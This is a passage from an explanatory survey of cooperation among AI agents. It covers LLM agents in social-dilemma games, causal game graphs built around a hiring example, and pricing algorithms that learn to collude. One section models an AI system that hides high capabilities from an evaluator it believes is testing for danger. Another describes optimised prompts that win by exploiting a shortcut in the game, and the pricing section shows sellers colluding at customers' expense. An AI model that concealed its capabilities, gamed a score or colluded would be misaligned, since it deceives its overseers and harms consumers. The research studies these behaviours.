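- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players change partners each round and see what a new partner did before. In one version they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Under mediation, a player can let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance. A good rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.
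- Under contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

In this study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Now suppose both sign a contract under which any defector pays the other player 2. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 + 2 = 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, because the payments cancel when both defect. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does. In the experiment, each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, and the agents voted on which proposal to use.

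The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earn more repeatedly gain a larger share of the population.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | not calculated |
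| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, as long as future rounds are likely enough in the arrangements that depend on them. Universal defection remains an equilibrium. The large differences in the table therefore reflect how these models used the arrangements.

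The models did not use these mechanisms equally well. Under mediation, both versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned about 86% of the cooperative payoff and GPT-5.2 earned 76%, but GPT-4o earned 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%, which the researchers attribute to its being too generous towards occasional defectors. Contracts work well partly because the whole group needs only one sound proposal, which weaker models just have to accept.

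Agents cooperated less with partners who had a good reputation, meaning they had cooperated in the previous round, than with partners who had no record. They cooperated least with partners who had just defected, defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. Agents also cooperated less when they had more information about a partner's history.

Selection raised cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts because models that failed to cooperate earned less and their share of the population shrank. The simulation changes only the models' shares of the population, whereas the training by Piche and colleagues changes the model itself. The simulation does not show whether contracts would still work among agents trained to find loopholes in them.

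### Contributing the same amount whatever the risk

The models in CoopEval were told to pursue their own points. Huynh, Pham and colleagues mostly left the goal unstated in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026). In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with probability p.

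If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). At p = 0.1 this average is 36, so a group that cares about average payoffs should not contribute. At p = 0.9 it is 4, so the group should reach the target. The two options have the same average payoff at p = 0.5.

The researchers tested groups of Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All except Grok 4.20 contributed about the same amount, close to the fair share of 20, at every risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half their games when the risk was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1.

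A very cautious player might reasonably pay 20 to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain paying when the risk is zero, because the contribution then protects nobody and is lost. The table shows the average contribution per player at zero risk under three prompts. The original prompt uses terms such as "climate account" and says that the group must reach the target. The neutral prompt removes such language. The third prompt uses the neutral wording and adds that only the player's own final cash matters.

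| Model | Original | Neutral | Neutral, with a stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Stating the goal made a large difference for three models, but most of them still did not adjust their contributions to the size of the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly did, contributing 7.7 at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal.

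A group of copies of one model can look cooperative for reasons that no longer hold when a different model joins. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, nearly always by contributing exactly 2 per player per round, which left no margin for error. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, and when one copy of it replaced a Gemini player, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

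Selection had a different effect than in CoopEval. Everyone in a group faces the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes least always does best within that group. In a simulated population of six agents, selection at p = 0.9 favoured Qwen3-235B, and 47% of groups reached the target, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a larger, mixed population at moderate or high risk, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Selection for high earners therefore helps a group only if the rules or population structure stop low contributors from gaining at the group's expense.

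### Paying to warn somebody else

Someone who checks a colleague's work spends the effort, while the colleague gets most of the benefit. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, July 2026) turns this problem into a text game. Each agent has a case with several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by making a query. Querying lowers that agent's payoff by 0.10 and means giving up the chance to earn 0.35 on its own task. After querying, the agent can post a warning before both make their final choices. Each agent earns 0.55 if both query, warn and choose correctly, compared with 0.35 if both keep to their own tasks.

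The test covered fourteen open models and four frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol pairs succeeded in every game, Claude Opus 4.8 pairs in 78%, Muse Spark 1.1 pairs in 22%, and Claude Fable 5 pairs in none. The best open model, OLMo3.1-32B, succeeded in 27% of games, and many open models never succeeded. Some of these failures had little to do with willingness to help. Mistral NeMo 12B gave valid answers only 7% of the time, and Gemma-2-2B queried often but seldom passed on what it found.

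To isolate the incentive, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that a query guaranteed the team's success and its absence guaranteed failure. The focal agent received a share α of the value of success, which was 1 in total. A query cost it k plus the 0.35 from its own task, so querying paid if

α > 0.35 + k.

At k = 0.10, for example, an agent needed a share of more than 45%. Across nine query costs, the share at which agents began to query differed from the formula's prediction by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8.

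Claude Fable 5 queried in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, though it had correctly answered every question about which choice gave the higher payoff. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Yet in the full game, where it had to rely on its partner, Fable 5 almost entirely stopped querying once the cost reached 0.15. Taken alone, the two tests would support opposite conclusions about whether Fable 5 is selfish.

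Claude Opus 4.8 is also hard to classify, despite its small average error. It queried in 15% of cases just below the threshold but in 46% of all cases where querying was a loss. It therefore responded to the incentive near the threshold but did not consistently maximise its own payoff.

### Reasoning about incentives or recognising a game

A model might defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it has compared the payoffs, or because it learned from many texts that rational players defect. Renaming the moves is not enough to tell which reason applies. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels, but its prompt listed the familiar payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, and a model could recognise the game from those numbers alone.

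Some indirect evidence suggests that familiarity with a game matters. The models in CoopEval did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or because it is so common in training data. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round even when the game would probably repeat.

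Games invented for a study provide a cleaner test. The threshold in Malenfant's game changes with the query cost, so a model could not follow it by repeating a memorised answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices followed it closely, which is good evidence that they respond to stated incentives. Ordinary training also produced greedy behaviour in Trust-and-Split, whose standard solution a model cannot have learned from a textbook.

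But a model that can work out the incentives does not necessarily act on them. In the collective-risk game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer when asked which strategy paid more. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed nearly the same. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a question may prompt a calculation while a request to act brings out a default, such as contributing an equal share, but they have not tested this explanation.

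A model's score can also improve for reasons other than cooperation. Malenfant automatically optimised the prompts for Muse Spark 1.1, which raised team success from 22% to 100% but reduced the share of opportunities in which the agents queried from 51% to 0.3%. The optimised prompts relied on a pattern in the game, where the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one. With its original prompt, the model succeeded in 89% and 100% of these altered games.

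Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 100% with each of three optimised prompts, so the scores did not distinguish them. With one prompt it always queried and kept succeeding in the altered games, but with the other two it relied on the shortcut and failed in those games. Malenfant's remedy was to optimise prompts on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so that no shortcut can work in all of them.

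### Wording, talk and lessons

In the collective-risk game, moral language had little effect, but a stated goal had a large effect. This makes it harder to interpret the results of Tonini and Galke, who compared repeated play, rivalry between teams, and the two combined. Two of their three small models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 Reasoning, cooperated most in the combined condition. But the prompts also set a different goal in each condition (a high personal score, a high team score, or both), so part of the effect may come from the instructions rather than the rivalry.

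Communication can be very effective when the agents' interests mostly agree. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a Stag Hunt. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each model could send a single word first. An agent that expects the others to hunt the stag wants to join them, so it has good reason to do what it said it would.

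Promises to cooperate are less useful when agents can gain by breaking them. In a public goods game with punishment that multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128. Agents that announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment, and punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. With a multiplier of 4, messages brought contributions to 100% and raised payoffs slightly. If the four players share the pot equally, as is standard, a player gets back 1.6/4 = 0.4 of each token contributed in the first case and the full token in the second. Players in the second case therefore lose nothing by contributing, so it is no longer a social dilemma.

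Madmoun and Lahlou also tested whether experience in easier games would prepare agents for the game with punishment. The agents first played a curriculum of two short Prisoner's Dilemmas and a short public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson based on the record of play, and the researchers added the lesson to the agents' next prompts. Agents with the full curriculum earned an average of 153.6, which was 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents with no curriculum.

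The models' weights never changed, so this was not training in the sense used by Piche and colleagues. The lessons, rather than the sequence of games, seem to have caused the damage. When the researchers kept the sequence but replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the average payoff was 251.1, higher than with no curriculum. Defection is sensible in a Prisoner's Dilemma known to last three rounds, but the agents carried that lesson into a longer game in which punishment could have sustained cooperation. Agents given the lessons expected betrayal on the basis of earlier games in 62% of the reasoning the researchers examined, compared with under 5% for agents given the neutral advice. A curriculum that began with games like the Stag Hunt might have taught a better lesson, but the researchers did not try one.

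## A hiring game drawn as a graph

Experiments with language-model agents often don't show why an agent defects. With the graphical approach, an analyst starts from what each agent knows and wants and works out what it would do. In the early 2000s, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs, see the first section) to represent and solve games efficiently. Hammond, Fox and colleagues extended MAIDs to questions about cause and effect in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Their main example is a hiring game based on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence.

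### The game and its graph

A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and knows which they are. The worker decides whether to go to university, and then a firm's automated hiring system decides whether to offer a job. The system observes whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is hard-working. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Studying subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm's payoff depends only on whom it hires or rejects.

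| | Worker is hard-working | Worker is lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hires | 3 | −2 |
| Firm rejects | −1 | 0 |

The graph has five nodes: the worker's temperament, the decision to study, the decision to hire, and a payoff for each side. Arrows run from temperament to the study decision and to both payoffs, from studying to hiring and to the worker's payoff, and from hiring to both payoffs. No arrow runs from temperament to hiring, because the firm can't see temperament, or from studying to the firm's payoff, because the firm gains nothing from the degree itself.

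A decision rule gives the probability of each action for each observation the agent might make at that decision. The worker's rule has two numbers, the probability of studying if hard-working and the probability of studying if lazy. The firm's rule also has two, one for graduates and one for everyone else. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules, and here each agent has only one rule.

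Once the rules are in place, the probability of any course of events is a product with one factor for each node, conditional on the nodes with arrows into it:

P(temperament, study, hire) = P(temperament) × P(study | temperament) × P(hire | study).

If 3/4 of workers are lazy, 2/3 of lazy workers study and the firm hires 2/5 of graduates, the probability that a worker is lazy, studies and gets the job is 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/5 = 0.2.

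### What the missing arrows imply

A test called d-separation shows which facts in the graph carry no information about others, without requiring any of the numbers. The analyst traces every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether the known facts block each one.

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless the analyst knows B or something downstream of B.

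If every path is blocked, the two nodes are independent given what the analyst knows.

One path between temperament and hiring is the chain from temperament through studying to hiring, and knowing whether the worker studied blocks it. Every other path between them passes through a payoff that is a collider. So if we already know that a worker has a degree, we learn nothing more about their temperament from the firm's job offer.

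The collider rule is less intuitive. Suppose the analyst learns that the firm's payoff was negative. The firm must have either hired a lazy worker or rejected a hard-working one. If the analyst then learns that the firm rejected the worker, the worker must have been hard-working. The firm's decision and the worker's diligence are otherwise independent, but knowing something about the payoff connects them.

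### Which rules an agent needs to know

Decision rule A is strategically relevant to decision rule B if changing A could change which version of B is best. Koller and Milch found a way to check this with d-separation. The analyst adds a node for rule A, with an arrow into the decision it governs, then treats decision B and everything its agent sees when making it as known. Rule A is relevant if an open path leads from the new node to a payoff of B's agent that decision B can affect.

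The worker has to choose before the firm does, so the path from the firm's rule through the hiring decision to the worker's payoff is open. The firm's rule is therefore relevant to the worker's choice, since studying is worthwhile only if a degree helps to get a job.

In the other direction, a path runs from the worker's rule to the study decision, back up to temperament, and down to the firm's payoff. The path is open because the study decision is a collider on it and the firm observes that decision. The worker's rule is relevant to the firm's choice because the firm can't judge what a degree is worth without knowing which workers get one.

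The relevance graph has a node for each decision rule, and an arrow from one rule to another if the first is relevant to the second. In the hiring game, the two arrows form a cycle.

The cycle would disappear if the firm could see the worker's temperament. Temperament is the middle of a fork on the path just described, so knowing it blocks the path. The firm would hire hard-working workers (a payoff of 3 rather than −1) and reject lazy ones (0 rather than −2), whether or not they had studied. The worker would then have no reason to study.

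### One decision at a time, or all together

If the relevance graph has no cycles, an analyst can solve the game one decision at a time, starting with a rule that no other rule is relevant to. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. The first fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly, but it may break something if it moves quickly. The second sees how fast the first is moving and decides whether to patrol. A patrol can repair breakages, but it uses energy and may get in the first robot's way. The table shows the expected payoffs, with the first robot's listed first.

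| | Second robot patrols | Second robot does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| First robot moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

The first robot's rule is not relevant to the second's, because the second robot sees the actual move. So we can solve the second robot's decision first. It should patrol after a quick move (for a payoff of 5 rather than 4) and not after a slow one (6 rather than 5). The first robot then gets 2 at either speed. We can break the tie by supposing that the second robot occasionally makes a mistake. A mistake raises the first robot's payoff to 4 if it moved quickly and lowers it to 1 if it moved slowly, so moving quickly is better.

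Solving the game in this order also excludes threats that an agent would not carry out. It is a Nash equilibrium for the first robot to move quickly and the second to patrol whatever happens, because the first robot would get only 1 by slowing down. But if the first robot did slow down, the second would do better not to patrol.

In the hiring game, neither rule can be worked out before the other, so we have to look for a pair of rules that are best responses to each other. Hammond and colleagues assume in their examples that half of all workers are hard-working. The calculations below use their payoffs but assume that a quarter are, so the results are not in their paper.

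Let h be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given whether they have a degree. The firm's expected payoff is 3h − 2(1 − h) = 5h − 2 from hiring and −h from rejecting. The firm therefore prefers to hire if h is above 1/3, and is indifferent at 1/3.

If only hard-working workers studied, the firm would hire every graduate, and a lazy worker could gain 5 − 2 = 3 by studying too. If everyone studied, only a quarter of graduates would be hard-working. The firm would hire none of them, and nobody would have a reason to study. In one equilibrium, all hard-working workers and 2/3 of lazy workers study, which makes the share of hard-working graduates

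h = (1/4) / (1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3) = 1/3.

The firm is then indifferent between hiring a graduate and not, and it hires 40% of them. A lazy worker gains 5 × 0.4 − 2 = 0 from studying, and so is indifferent between studying and not, while a hard-working one gains 1. Workers without a degree are all lazy, so the firm hires none of them. Three quarters of workers study and 40% of those get jobs, so 30% of all workers are hired.

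The firm's payoffs determine how many lazy workers study, and the workers' payoffs determine how many graduates the firm hires, so we can't solve either side's decision separately.

In another equilibrium, nobody studies and the firm hires nobody. This holds as long as the firm would hire at most 20% of any graduates who did appear, because then even a hard-working worker would gain nothing from a degree.

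### Sending everyone to university

A causal game is a MAID whose arrows stand for causation, so an analyst can use it to compute the effects of changing part of the game. In the equilibrium with students, seeing that a worker has a degree raises the probability that the worker is hard-working from 1/4 to 1/3, but forcing a worker to get a degree leaves it at 1/4. The analyst represents the forced choice by setting the study decision to "yes" and removing the arrow from temperament into it.

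In a game, the effect of such a change also depends on whether the other agents can respond. A post-policy intervention happens after the agents' policies are fixed, so the analyst solves the game and then alters it. If the agents know about the change when they choose their policies, it is a pre-policy intervention, and the analyst alters the game before solving it. Hammond and colleagues represent both kinds in a mechanised graph, which adds a node for each decision rule and each table of probabilities or payoffs. Changing the study decision directly leaves the firm's rule unchanged, while changing the rule behind that decision allows the firm to adapt.

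Suppose the government forces everyone to study, starting from the equilibrium with students. If the firm's policy is already fixed, it still hires 40% of graduates, which now means 40% of all workers. If the government announces the plan beforehand, the firm knows that a degree no longer carries information. Only a quarter of applicants are hard-working, so hiring is worth 5/4 − 2 = −0.75 and rejecting is worth −0.25, and the firm hires no one.

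| | Workers hired | Average payoff, workers | Average payoff, firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30% | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Everyone studies, firm's policy fixed | 40% | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| Everyone studies, firm adapts | 0% | −1.75 | −0.25 |

Testing the plan without the firm's knowledge would therefore make it look good for employment, even though announcing it would leave every worker with the cost of a degree and no job. This is the fourth of the six questions in the first section. The graph helps because the analyst has to specify who can adapt.

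The result also depends on whether the share of hard-working workers is above the firm's hiring threshold. Hammond and colleagues consider a lottery that sends a random half of workers to university, when half of all workers are hard-working. If the firm knows about the lottery, a degree again carries no information, but the firm hires everyone because 1/2 is above its threshold of 1/3. The average worker gets 5 − 1/2 × 1.5 = 4.25.

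The effect of an intervention also depends on which equilibrium the agents were in. If no workers had been studying, sending them all to university without the firm's knowledge would get jobs for at most 20% of them. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal question as a set of values, one for each equilibrium, unless the analyst has a reason to favour one of them. They apply the same method to insurance prices, which the next section covers.

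Often only some of the agents know about a change. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to these cases. For example, suppose the government pays 1 towards every degree, so that studying costs a hard-working worker nothing and a lazy one 1. (These figures, too, are new calculations from the original payoffs.)

- If neither side knows in advance, 30% of workers get jobs, as before.
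- If only the workers know, all lazy workers study, because this is now worth 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1 to them. The firm still hires 40% of graduates, so 40% of workers get jobs.
- If both sides know, the corresponding equilibrium has the firm hiring only 20% of graduates, since at any higher rate all lazy workers would study. Three quarters of workers study, so 15% get jobs.

Mishra and colleagues also use causal games to represent commitment, where an agent gains by binding itself to a policy before the others choose theirs. In the original hiring game, the firm could publicly commit to hiring 39% of graduates and nobody else. A lazy worker would then lose 0.05 on average by studying, so only hard-working workers would study. The firm's average payoff would be 1/4 × (0.39 × 3 − 0.61) = 0.14, compared with −0.25 in the equilibrium. The commitment has to be binding because once only hard-working workers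 have degrees, the firm would rather hire every graduate, and if workers expect that, lazy ones will study too.

### Three games with the same graph

If neither hunter sees the other's choice, the Stag Hunt has the same graph as the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section, with no arrow between the two decisions. So does the matching game with the letters A and B from the section on unfamiliar partners. Vonk and colleagues also draw this graph for a version of Chicken. The graph leaves out the payoff values, so it doesn't show how these games differ.

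| Game | Nash equilibria without random choices |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt the stag, or neither does |
| Matching game | Both choose A, or both choose B |

This is the main limit of what an analyst can learn from structure alone. The three games also share a relevance graph, in which each player's rule is relevant to the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, neither player needs to know the other's rule, because defecting is better whatever the other does. An arrow in a relevance graph means only that one rule would matter to another under some payoffs, so an analyst needs the game's actual payoffs to find out whether it does. A missing arrow rules out the dependence under any payoffs.

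Predicting whether the agents will cooperate requires an assumption about how they choose, as well as the payoffs. Hammond and colleagues make this assumption an explicit part of the model. They usually assume that each agent plays a best response, but they also allow for agents that accept any policy close enough to the best one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If both players accept anything within 2 of the best available payoff, mutual cooperation is a possible outcome.

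The training experiments show why the assumption matters. Independent learners and LOLA agents ended up near different equilibria of the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and no graph of the game could have shown which equilibrium each algorithm would reach.

Vonk and colleagues report that applications of causal game theory remain limited, partly because researchers find the models hard to understand and implement. They also say that finding out the players' payoffs is demanding.

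### Graphs compared with game trees

Analysts usually draw a game with several moves as a tree that branches at every chance event and decision. The tree for the hiring game has eight endpoints, and the firm's decision appears in four places, which the analyst has to group in pairs to show that the firm can't see temperament. In the graph, the firm's decision appears once, and the lack of an arrow from temperament to that decision shows that the firm can't see it.

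Trees also grow much faster than graphs. For 20 yes-or-no events in a row, each depending only on the one before, a full tree has 2²⁰ endpoints, or just over a million. The graph has 20 nodes, and 39 probabilities are enough to describe it (one for the first event and two for each of the others). Hammond and colleagues prove that an analyst can convert a game from either form to the other without changing its Nash equilibria.

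A graph can also show that a game splits into parts when the tree doesn't. In a variant of the hiring game, the firm cares only about whether the worker has a degree, not about temperament. The worker's rule is then no longer relevant to the firm's, so we can solve the firm's decision first. The tree has the same shape as before, and because the firm still can't see temperament, no branch can be treated as a separate, smaller game.

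The difference affects which equilibria can be ruled out. Suppose the firm in this variant would profit from hiring graduates and lose by hiring anyone else. It is a Nash equilibrium for nobody to study and the firm to hire nobody, because the firm never meets a graduate. A standard way to rule out such equilibria is to require the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be analysed on its own. In the tree this requirement rules out nothing, but in the graph it means the firm has to hire any graduate who appears, so workers study.

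*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) takes up the idea of solving a model in parts. Its models describe decisions that recur over time and can include an agent's limited memory. So far they cover only one agent, and Benthall and Lujan leave models with several agents for future work.

Trees suit some games better. If one path ends after a single move and another continues for many more, a tree shows this directly, while a graph includes every later decision even when play never reaches it. Trees can also represent games in which the order of moves varies. If a coin toss decides which of two firms sets its price first, either firm's price may depend on the other's, but a MAID can't contain arrows in both directions because its arrows must never form a loop. Game theorists have also studied trees for longer and have worked out more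 ways to choose between equilibria for them.

### Agents that forget

An agent has perfect recall if, at every decision, it knows all its earlier choices and everything it knew when it made them. Programs don't always have perfect recall, and an agent without it may be unable to coordinate its own random choices.

For example, suppose an agent has to send two packages past a guard, who can watch only one of two doors. The agent wins if both packages go through the unwatched door, and otherwise the guard wins. When the agent sends the second package, it doesn't remember which door it used for the first. If it tosses a coin for each package, both go through the unwatched door only a quarter of the time. If the guard picks a door at random, the agent does better to use one particular door for both, which wins half the time. But a guard who expects this will watch that door, the agent will then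 prefer the other door, and the guard will follow. So there is no equilibrium if the agent has to randomize separately for each package. If it could toss one coin in advance and use the result for both, there would be an equilibrium in which it wins half the time.

Agents can avoid this problem without perfect recall. Hammond and colleagues show that an equilibrium with separate random choices exists if every agent has sufficient recall. An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph restricted to its own decisions has no cycles. In the package game, the agent's two rules are relevant to each other, which forms a cycle, so the agent lacks sufficient recall.

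### Agents that disagree about the game

Agents in a MAID are normally assumed to have correct beliefs about the game and correct higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe. In the hiring game, the firm knew how much studying lowered a worker's payoff and how many workers were lazy, and the workers knew that it knew. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*.

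In the example, a person is deciding whether to deploy an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system can report its capabilities truthfully or not. It gets 1 if the person deploys it and −1 if not. The person sees the true capabilities and is testing for honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the person, deploying a dishonest one is worth −5, and not deploying is worth 0. If the system understood this, it would tell the truth and the person would deploy it.

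The system instead believes that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities, and that the person sees only its report and wants to deploy it only if its capabilities are low. In this imagined game, one equilibrium is for the system always to report low capabilities and for the person to deploy it whenever it does. Deployment would then be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the person, which is better than not deploying. In the real game, a system with high capabilities hides them, the person notices, and the system isn't deployed, though it would have been if it had reported honestly. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game, so an analyst who used only one MAID would miss it.

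Foxabbott and colleagues represent the situation with a set of MAIDs. Each MAID specifies how likely each agent thinks it is that any given MAID in the set is the true one. This situation needs only two MAIDs, one for the true game and one for the imagined game. In the true game, the person believes they are playing the true game, while the system believes they are playing the imagined one. In the imagined game, both believe they are playing the imagined one. Following these beliefs from one MAID to the next gives what the person believes the system believes, and so on without end.

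The paper proves that Nash equilibria exist in this framework, but argues that they are often unrealistic when agents have conflicting beliefs about the game. As an alternative, it limits how many levels of belief the agents consider. The analyst finds the best response at the deepest level, uses it to find the best response one level up, and repeats this until every agent in the real game has a policy.

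## Pricing algorithms, studied by simulation and by graph

Researchers have used both methods to study pricing, where sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense. Some used reinforcement learning to train simulated sellers and tracked their prices. Hammond and colleagues modelled an insurance market as a graph and calculated the effects of banning one pricing practice.

### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

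Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to make. Most customers buy the cheaper version, some prefer the dearer one anyway, and some buy nothing if both cost too much. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

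q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents customers who buy nothing.

If the sellers met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.22. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one then cuts its price to 1.65, it earns 0.41 and the other earns 0.19. If both cut to 1.65, each earns 0.29. If 1.92 and 1.65 were the only prices available, the sellers would be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

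The programs could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each received as input both sellers' prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 states and each Q-table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the learning rate was 0.15 and the probability of trying a random price in round t was e^(−0.000004t). It fell to 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. A run ended when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. The programs had no information about demand, no way to send messages and no instruction to collude.

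The researchers measured profit gain, which is 0% at the one-round equilibrium and 100% at the monopoly price. It averaged 85% over 1,000 runs, which is a profit of about 0.32 per seller per round. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and the speed at which random pricing faded, the average gain stayed between 70% and 90%. The average gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When an extra seller entered and left the market at random, it fell below 60%.

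### Forcing one seller to cut its price

Many economists don't consider high prices alone to be collusion. The sellers must also reward high prices and punish low ones, so that undercutting is unprofitable. Such a scheme needs memory and patience, so Calvano and colleagues tested the algorithms with less of each. The profit gain was small without memory, and it fell to 16% when they lowered the discount factor, which measures patience, to 0.35.

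They then tested directly for punishment by forcing one seller in a trained pair to cut its price for one round, to whatever would earn it the most in that round. Both sellers then followed their learned rules. The other seller usually cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. For example, when both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the cut, and the seller forced to cut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

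After a small forced price cut, both sellers charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this suggests punishment, because prices that were simply returning to their stable level would not fall further first.

### Training that would take years

Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. The average at one typical setting was 850,000, or about eight years if sellers change prices every five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that real sellers may change prices only about once an hour, in which case a million rounds would last 114 years. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) adds that a real firm would lose so much money on random prices that in many industries it would go bankrupt or replace its managers.

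Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train their programs in a simulation first. However, a program trained this way then faces a rival it wasn't trained against. When they paired sellers from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs kept learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but at five minutes per round this would still take months.

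Faster algorithms are a more promising answer to the objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* finds that a more advanced class of algorithms learns collusive prices much faster in some runs, with each seller's policy a best response to the other's. According to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), deep Q-networks also learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learners, but with slightly lower profits. When the two were paired, however, the deep Q-network exploited the ordinary Q-learner instead of colluding with it, so a faster algorithm may not lead to collusion if only one seller uses it.

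### How much depends on the settings

The 10,000 combinations show that the result doesn't depend on a single choice of learning rate, but all of them use the same basic algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all. It also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

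A Q-learner normally updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which short-sighted sellers also updated their estimates for the other prices, using what those prices would have earned. Prices fell to the competitive level. This suggests that in some simulations prices are high because the sellers never learn what a lower price would earn.

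The number of available prices matters too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measure prices on a scale from 0 (the one-round equilibrium) to 1 (the monopoly price). With training fixed at 2 million rounds, the average price fell from 0.64 with 15 available prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues had still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. The two studies use different measures and trained their sellers differently, so the figures don't directly contradict each other, but they leave the size of the effect in doubt.

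### Punishment, or just a return to old prices?

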